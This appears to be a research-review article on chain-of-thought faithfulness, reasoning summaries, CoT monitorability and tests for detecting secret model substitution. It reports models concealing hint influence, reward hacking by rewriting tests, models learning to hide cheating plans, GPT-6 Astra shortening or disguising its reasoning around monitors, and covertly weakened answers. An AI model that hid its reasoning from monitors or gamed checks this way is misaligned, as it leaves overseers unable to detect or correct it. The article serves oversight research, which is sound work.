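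Raina and colleagues judged only that written assessment. They compared the hidden reasoning to a student's notes during an exam, or to a court's private deliberations. A court's judgment does not report everything the judges considered, but a lawyer can still test whether its conclusion follows from the facts and the law. Customers can likewise ask a model to state its grounds in the answer and then assess them on their merits. They should ask for a justification rather than a transcript, because Anthropic's newer models may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

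However, a good justification does not guarantee a correct answer. Three law students rated the model's assessments as more comprehensive when the prompt included an expert's step-by-step legal method (4.45 out of 5 on average) than when the prompt was plain (3.95). But the model predicted 77 percent of outcomes correctly with the expert's method and 82 percent without it, a difference of one case out of 22. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77 percent.

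Hidden reasoning also limits research. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 12 open models and leaves out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, because their APIs provide only summaries of their reasoning and a comparison would be "apples-to-oranges". Much of what outsiders can learn directly about raw reasoning therefore comes from open-weight models, and may not hold for the commercial models most people use.

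Summaries can still be useful to researchers. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* can check the steps of a long summary and trace how they depend on each other, although in less detail than with the raw reasoning. An error it finds could have come from the reasoning model or the summarizer.

### How well summaries match the reasoning

Summaries are sometimes missing even when the model has done a lot of reasoning. Raina and colleagues used three prompts. The summary was empty in 50 percent of cases when the prompt described only the task and the answer format, 20 percent when it included the expert's legal method, and 7 percent when it had the model work out a method from the court's official guide before applying it.

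The model's reasoning averaged 1,709 tokens per answer with the plain prompt, 2,016 with the expert's method and 3,550 with the guide. So summaries were missing less often when the model reasoned more, which fits Google's explanation that a model may reason too little to produce one. But even 1,709 tokens is enough to summarize, since it is longer than the average visible answer. The study used only 30 cases, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample.

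A larger experiment found fewer missing reasoning summaries. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 scholarly references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low effort and once at high effort. The model returned no summary in 138 of the low-effort runs and 101 of the high-effort runs.

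Mobini and colleagues also tested whether a careful-sounding summary signals a better answer. They had GPT-5.5 score each summary for signs of care, such as admitting uncertainty or checking authors and titles. High effort produced longer and more careful-sounding summaries, and raised the share of references that matched a real publication from 78.3 to 84.8 percent. But at a given level of effort, more careful-sounding summaries did not consistently come with more accurate references. Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower scores than GPT-5.5 but also rated the high-effort summaries as more careful.

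GPT-5.5 had no search tool in this experiment, so when a summary described checking a reference, the model could only have been comparing it with what it had learned in training. A reader who took "check" to mean that the model had looked the reference up would have been wrong.

Summaries can still preserve useful information. Mobini and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study by Algaba and colleagues, who could compare summaries with the full text because they used five open-weight models. When the original question was unavailable, summaries contained most of the information in the full reasoning that helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the question was available, as it normally is to a customer, summaries added little. The summaries came from open-weight models, and a company's own summarizer may do better or worse.

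Direct evidence about commercial summaries is scarce because outsiders normally can't see the original reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning behind commercial models' answers was more detailed than the summaries the companies provide. Summaries are supposed to leave out detail, so this alone is no fault. But readers can't tell whether the missing text was repetition or the step the answer depended on, and the experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that people often don't notice when an important step is missing.

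### What a reader can infer from a summary

A summary is most useful as a list of things to check. Suppose a model advises a company to cancel a supply contract, and the summary mentions a clause that allows cancellation with 30 days' notice. The company can look for the clause. If it doesn't exist, the advice is doubtful. If it does, it is a good reason for the advice, whether or not the hidden reasoning gave it the same importance as the summary did.

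If the summary leaves out a penalty for early cancellation, the company should not conclude that the model overlooked the penalty or judged it harmless, because the summarizer may have dropped that part. The model may also have been uncertain even if the summary gives a definite "30 days", and it may have reasoned before answering even if the summary is empty. In each case, the company would have to read the contract or ask a new question.

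Signs of trouble deserve more weight than reassurance. If the summary includes a warning that the model could not open an attachment and estimated the figures, the customer should check the figures before using them. The warning may be mistaken, but checking usually takes little effort. A statement that the model "verified" the figures is a poor reason to skip the check, unless the log shows that the model opened the file.

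A company that stores summaries to explain its decisions later should label them as the provider's account of the reasoning. Even a perfect summary could include only what was in the chain of thought, which may itself leave out what led the model to its answer.

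## Testing whether a chain of thought reflects how the answer was reached

Even a customer with the full chain of thought could not be sure that it describes how the model reached its answer. A language model produces each token, including those in the chain of thought, through a huge number of parallel calculations, and nothing guarantees that the chain of thought describes those calculations.

Researchers can sometimes check a model's stated reasoning against how it reached its answer by tracing activity inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, by Lindsey and colleagues, of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked about its method, the model described adding digit by digit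 and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup table.

Many researchers rely on the assumption that a chain of thought matches the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7 percent contained methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. An earlier version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall share at almost 25 percent.

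### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. It can leave out the rest of the computation. Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose perimeter the model has to find. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. They set four conditions for such an explanation:

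- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model writes the same steps but ends with 32 cm. If it doesn't mention the line, its stated steps are not the real reason for the answer.
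- **Completeness.** The explanation discloses all the critical causes of the answer.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or the law.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first position is more convincing, because an accurate account of a model's reasoning would include any bad logic the model used to reach its answer.

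Some failures take more access to the model to find than others. If a model writes that the third side is 16 cm and then uses 13 cm in the next line, a careful reader can spot this from the text alone. The influence of a misleading line in the question may not show in the text, but an outsider can expose it by asking the question with and without the line. A shortcut like the lookup table leaves no sign in the text, so finding it requires looking inside the model.

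### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Select the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

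If the hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the 40 chains mention it, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. The other 30 chains give different reasons for answers that the model apparently chose because of the hint.

Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included a hint pointing to the right answer, a simple test would have attributed all 16 changes to the hint and counted the chains as unfaithful for not mentioning it, even though the answers changed without one.

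Researchers therefore need to subtract the changes that happen by chance. Suppose the researcher in the invented example repeats the questions without a hint, and 15 answers move to the option the hint would have favored. The hint then accounts for only about 25 of the 40 changes. If all 10 mentions belong to those 25, the disclosure rate is 40 percent rather than 25 percent. This corrects only the total, because the researcher can't tell which of the 40 answers changed by chance.

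The size of the correction is also open to dispute. According to METR, Anthropic's later research assumed that a model that guesses is equally likely to pick any option, which corrects too little when the model has already ruled out one or two of them. METR avoided the problem by using mathematics questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and keeping only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. Young's published procedure does not correct for guessing. The error is probably smaller there, because the hints pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option and the models ran on a setting that minimizes random variation.

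### What the tests have found

Two papers from 2023 began much of this debate. The online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. In one version, the correct option always came in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

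Lanham and colleagues instead edited the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the text. The results varied widely between tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they also varied with model size, and a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain of thought more than both smaller and larger models in the same family did.

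In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Young adds that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them in their chains of thought less than 2 percent of the time.

These rates vary between models and between studies of the same model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by James Chua and Owain Evans, found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues give its figures as 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, and suggests that the hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and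 the judge used a broader definition of disclosure.

Young's study is one of the largest so far. It covers 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on the number of parameters a model used. Models disclosed 79.4 percent of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9 percent of those presented as a professor's opinion and 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower rates are a concern for ordinary users, whose prompts are far more likely to include an opinion than a stolen answer key.

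The measured disclosure rate depends almost as much on how the chains are judged as on which model is tested. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint, the rate was 69.7 percent. A second method, which accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase and sent the rest to three AI judges, gave 82.6 percent. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the two rates were 53.9 and 97.3 percent. A chain that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds could count as disclosure under the second method but not the first.

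Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers, using a rough word search that found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, although the answers may leave out the hint just because a model that has to pick one option writes a short answer. A customer who sees only the answer would miss most of the disclosures.

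*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports on 9,154 trials run in December 2025 with 11 models, including commercial ones. With an ordinary prompt, only 20.7 percent of responses mentioned the hint, ranging from 2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 57.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. These figures look worse than those of Chen and colleagues but aren't comparable, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. In one trial, a tag falsely marked "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. Mehta counts this as an omission, although the tag had no visible effect on the answer.

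Mehta's other figures allow a fairer estimate. In one condition of the main experiment, the prompt told models to report hints, and every response did. In the other 3,819 trials, the model followed the hint without mentioning it 382 times, or 10 percent of the time. This estimate is still approximate, because software detected mentions by searching for words as common as "notice" and nobody checked its accuracy.

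The same study shows why asking a model about hints is a poor solution. When the prompt told models to report any hints, they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4 percent of the time, but asking this suggested that there was one. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

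Omissions also occur outside multiple-choice tests. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason step by step and then summarize documents whose central claim was false or offensive. Models often altered the claim without telling the reader. When GPT-4o did this, its written reasoning usually discussed structure or style and never mentioned the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often argued openly that the document was misinformation, which gives anyone reading the reasoning some warning.

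### Whether hint tests exaggerate the problem

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text about a complex computation has to leave things out, so leaving out the hint does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, as in earlier work, it classed at least 80 percent of the chains as unfaithful. They then examined those chains in other ways.

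Researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, which showed that the model had been using the text in those cases. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. In a further analysis, they found that chains could pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

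These results support causal relevance but provide little evidence about completeness, which the hint test measures. A chain that invents reasons for the professor's answer may well help steer the model toward that answer. It would then pass the three-dots test but still mislead anyone reading it to learn why the model chose that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question and estimated how often at least one in a given number would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, Google's small model gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90 percent with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 percent. For hints in the form of tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete. But this standard is lenient, because a customer usually sees one chain at most, and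 even if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so with a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That seems right for medicine or law, where one undisclosed influence can decide a case. The objection is weaker when someone reads a chain of thought only to catch serious misbehavior, which is the use METR's experiment addresses.

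METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model has little need to write down a clue it understands at a glance, but it needs the scratchpad for one that takes several steps to work out. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight, with a remark that adding four to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the target is 15.

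METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B to solve clues without reasoning first, to find out which ones they could not use without a chain of thought. It then examined 21,272 runs with those clues. Only three of these runs plausibly had a chain of thought that neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out, and even those three may have been mislabeled.

This is strong evidence that those models could not easily hide complex reasoning, but the setting was artificial. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR strongly instructed the models to use them, which may also have encouraged the models to mention them. METR also warns that simple behavior may not appear in the chain of thought, such as flattering the user or considering a protected characteristic like race when reviewing a resume.

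### From faithfulness to monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can detect misbehavior. An incomplete explanation can still be easy to monitor. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead change the test so that the broken program passes. If it writes "easiest to make the test always return true", it leaves out why it chose to cheat, but any reader can see that it did. Conversely, a complete record in an unreadable private shorthand would be faithful but nearly useless to a monitor.

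In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model during training. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, which means earning a high score by subverting the task. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning was fully faithful, but concludes that it is "not devoid of signal relevant for monitoring". According to Zaman and Srivastava, Korbak and colleagues (2025) also value chains of thought for monitoring but warn against relying on them alone.

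METR had OpenAI's o3 read chains of thought and decide whether the model had used a clue. It identified 99.3 percent of the cases where the model had used one, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2 percent of the runs without a clue. Detection stayed at about 99 percent even for easy clues, which the models often didn't mention. However, the runs without clues used easier questions, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

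Those rates would also be less impressive if the behavior were rare. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a detector that wrongly flags 3.8 percent of innocent runs would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. A lab could still use the detector to choose which runs to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a model had misbehaved.

### How training can spoil the evidence

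In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader also reads the chain of thought, the model may learn to hide a plan to cheat rather than abandon it. For this reason, OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

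OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs, despite its policy against doing so. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

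Anthropic disclosed similar errors. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research reports that the grader could see the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

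Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes had the fault, the chance of missing it in 100 independent samples would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood also says that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in its safety case, so the errors do not undermine all of its safety work.

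Customers could not have discovered any of this, because only the labs have the training records. Both companies deserve credit for reporting their mistakes. But the errors went unnoticed while the affected models were in use, so a lab could have sincerely said it had kept the policy and been wrong.

Avoiding direct grading may not be enough, either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models seem to write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which graders read. He suspects that what the models learn from training on answers therefore carries over to the chain of thought.

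### GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. The company says Astra tends to produce shorter and less informative chains of thought and has a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

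The evidence on necessity is more troubling because it weakens METR's main reason for optimism, which is that a monitor should be able to see reasoning that the model has to write down to complete a task. With reasoning turned off, Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models could, so more kinds of misbehavior might not need visible planning.

OpenAI measured monitorability by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer questions about what Astra had done. Some tests resemble the hint test, while in others the monitor must identify which steps the tested model took or whether it tried to cheat. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed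 for longer chains.

Two tests showed a gap between the chain of thought and how the answer was reached, even when the chains were long. In one, a patient's opinion included in the question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave what looked like an independent reason. Turpin and colleagues described the same failure in 2023. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so customers could learn more from them on this test.

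Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In another test, Astra was asked to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

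Most of the evidence that Astra evades monitoring comes from tests that instructed it to, so it does not show that Astra routinely hides its thoughts. In one evaluation, however, merely telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra almost never completed an act of sabotage undetected when a specialized monitor saw both its actions and its reasoning.

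OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests found better behavior overall. In simulations of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less to the monitor, though the monitor would still see actions such as deleting a user's data.

The cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's chains of thought, but is still investigating. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for that limit,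 so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

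## Checking which model answered

Research on how a model reasons helps a customer only if that model is the one answering. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints almost twice as often as in an earlier study, and one suggested reason was that the hosted model may have changed. Customers can't confirm which model answered any request from the name in the reply, because the provider's server writes that name. Researchers have built tests that compare an endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. These tests are good at catching crude substitution by resellers, but they are much less useful for checking the labs themselves.

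### Why a provider might serve another model

The most obvious reason to secretly substitute one model for another is money. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-range OpenAI model. A reseller that charged for Astra but secretly served Luna would keep nearly all of the difference. A less drastic way to save money is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision so that it needs less computing power. A provider short of capacity might also send excess requests to a smaller model.

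Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a provider may also implement a model's sampling settings incorrectly, or add a hidden statistical pattern to the text to recognize its output later. Either would change the answers, and the customer might not be told.

Safety is another reason to send a request to a different model. Anthropic gave this reason when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and openly sent some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

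### Disclosed routing and hidden weakening

Customers who use Fable 5 through the API have some control over this routing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API response shows when Fable 5 has declined a request and which classifier was responsible. The customer can then have another Claude model try the request, either automatically or through their own software. Anthropic does not charge for a request that Fable 5 refuses before producing any output.

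Routing makes models harder to compare even when the lab discloses it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because it hands prompts over to that model. That score greatly understates the underlying model's ability.

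Fable 5 at first gave weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, with no such notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. By the day after launch, the company had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

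The critics learned about the weakened answers from the system card, and they might never have found them by testing. If the safeguard affected 0.03 percent of requests, someone sampling ordinary traffic at random would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request. They would then have to recognize that the answer was worse than it should have been. A tester who already suspected which topic was affected could have found the problem much faster by asking about it.

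### Comparing whole answers

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so an auditor can conclude little from a single odd answer. Model Equality Testing, developed by Gao and colleagues, compares many answers from a trusted copy of the model with many answers to the same prompts from the endpoint under test. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages. The model had to continue each extract, and the auditor collected an average of ten continuations per extract from each source.

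The test takes two answers to the same prompt and measures how often they have the same token or character in the same position. It does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the endpoint, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is:

distance = match within trusted copy + match within endpoint − 2 × match in mixed pairs

Suppose answers from the trusted copy match each other at 20 percent of positions, answers from the endpoint also match each other at 20 percent, and pairs with one answer from each source match at 14 percent. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.14, or 0.12. If the endpoint were running the same model as the trusted copy, the distance would be close to zero.

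Two sets of answers from the same model can differ by chance. To find out by how much, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and measures the distance between them. The endpoint fails if fewer than 5 percent of those distances are at least as large as the distance between its answers and the trusted copy's.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations to a model, either quantization or hidden patterns in its text, in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It was much worse at detecting a mild form of compression that stores each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected a completely different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

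In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. They used a stricter threshold of 1 percent and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's published model. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint run by Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. According to the paper, the company learned of the research only when it was published.

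Anything that changes the wording of a model's answers can make it fail the test, even if the provider has not swapped the model. A common example is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds before the customer's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five unchanged open-weight models with three different system prompts. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 10 of the 15 combinations. A system prompt consisting of a single space was enough to trigger a false flag for three of the five models.

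### Asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues compare models' factual answers instead of their wording. Their test, KBF, uses questions obscure enough that different models give different answers, but not so obscure that a single model's answer varies. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound, which GPT-5.4 reliably gives as 126°C. A wrong answer is just as useful if the model gives it consistently, because the test checks only whether answers match those from the official endpoint.

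To build the test, the auditor has the official endpoint generate numerical facts in 15 subject areas, such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor then asks about each fact several times under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer. For most models, the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. This left between 105 and 681 questions for each of the 16 models in the main experiment.

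The official endpoint does not always give the same answer to the same question. When Fang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 the questions again, 4.3 percent of its answers differed from the recorded ones. The auditor uses this rate to calculate a cautious upper limit on normal disagreement, then asks the endpoint under test the same questions and counts the mismatches. The endpoint fails if one serving the claimed model, with a mismatch rate at that upper limit, would produce that many mismatches less than 5 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers changed 1.3 percent of the time on the official endpoint, a reseller with 5.4 percent mismatches passed and one with 13.4 percent failed.

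In controlled tests, the researchers substituted the 16 models for one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in its price tier, and it flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the claimed model. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the replacement was in a more expensive tier, probably because a stronger model has learned many of the same facts. A dishonest reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the one-time cost of preparing the questions.

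KBF also tolerates system prompts. Across six combinations of system prompts and other settings, it flagged none of 30 honest endpoints, while Model Equality Testing flagged 29. But the same insensitivity makes it miss compressed models. It flagged none of the nine endpoints that served quantized versions of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, though a more sensitive question-by-question comparison identified four of them. A pass therefore doesn't show that a customer who pays for the full-precision model is getting it.

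Unusual instructions can still cause a false alarm. Kimi-K2 failed against its own reference when the system prompt told it to give approximate answers. A reseller could cheat by recognizing the test questions and sending only those to the real model. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions and keeping them private. The test still worked when Fang and colleagues rephrased the questions to look like ordinary requests.

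### Watching which tools a model chooses

Some AI products show the customer little text to compare. An agent that books meetings or sends emails works by calling tools, and its API may return only the calls. AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues, therefore uses the model's choice of tool when several would work equally well. For example, the test might offer Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo tools for the same email. Different models tend to choose different tools, which seems to be a result of their training.

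In the main version, the auditor runs each of 20 tasks 50 times on both the trusted copy and the endpoint, shuffling the order of the tools. For each task, the auditor calculates how often each source picked each tool, squares the differences, and adds them up. If the trusted copy picks Gmail 70 percent of the time, Outlook 20 percent and Yahoo 10 percent, and the endpoint picks them 40, 50 and 10 percent, that task contributes 0.3² + 0.3² + 0², or 0.18.

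To decide whether the total is too large, the auditor mixes the choices from both sources, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the total. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times, and the endpoint fails if its original total is larger than 95 percent of the recalculated ones.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and did not flag any model when comparing it with itself. It also told nine OpenAI models apart. In the experiment with added system prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15, compared with ten for Model Equality Testing.

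Wang and colleagues then tested nine endpoints available through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Seven passed AgentProv, but only one passed Model Equality Testing. Five of the nine showed signs of a hidden system prompt, which could explain part of the disagreement. Nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running, so the higher pass rate doesn't prove that AgentProv was right.

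A reseller could beat the test by serving the real model often enough. The endpoint passed when GPT-5.4 answered 40 percent of requests and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini answered the rest. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's choices worked less well. A small Qwen model trained on a larger one's choices passed on the tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

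All three tests compare an endpoint with one standard setup of the claimed model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CertClaim* that this is their main weakness, because an honest provider may have good reasons to use a different setup. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, with reasoning on or off, different system prompts, and official lower-precision versions. Every test they tried wrongly flagged the honest provider in at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every audit with reasoning off. KBF, which had seemed robust, flagged it in 67.5 percent of audits of one setup with reasoning on.

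Making the tests more tolerant does not solve this. Lu and colleagues found that three of the legitimate changes moved the model's behavior further from the standard setup than three modifications of its parameters did, including 4-bit compression. A test tolerant enough to clear every honest provider missed all three modifications. Collecting more data makes the false alarms worse, because harmless differences are also easier to detect in a larger sample.

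They propose instead to make the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor measures the real model in each of them, and rejects the endpoint only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. With the same evidence, this reduced false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6 to 1.4 percent. The method works only if someone specifies which configurations count as the model the customer is paying for. Providers rarely do this, even though a product name alone doesn't establish whether a compressed version would break the promise.

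### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A reseller can reduce the risk of getting caught by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose 10 percent of requests go to the cheaper model, and a test question exposes that model half the time it answers. Each question then has a 5 percent chance of revealing the substitution (0.10 × 0.5). With 60 questions, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

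This calculation assumes that the reseller diverts requests at random, decides separately for each question, keeps the rate constant and cannot recognize the test. It also assumes that the real model's answers always match, which is unrealistic. If 2 percent of them fail to match, an endpoint that always uses the real model has about a 70 percent chance of at least one mismatch in 60 questions. To keep false alarms below 5 percent, the auditor would have to require at least four mismatches. The chance of catching the reseller would then fall from 95 to about 59 percent.

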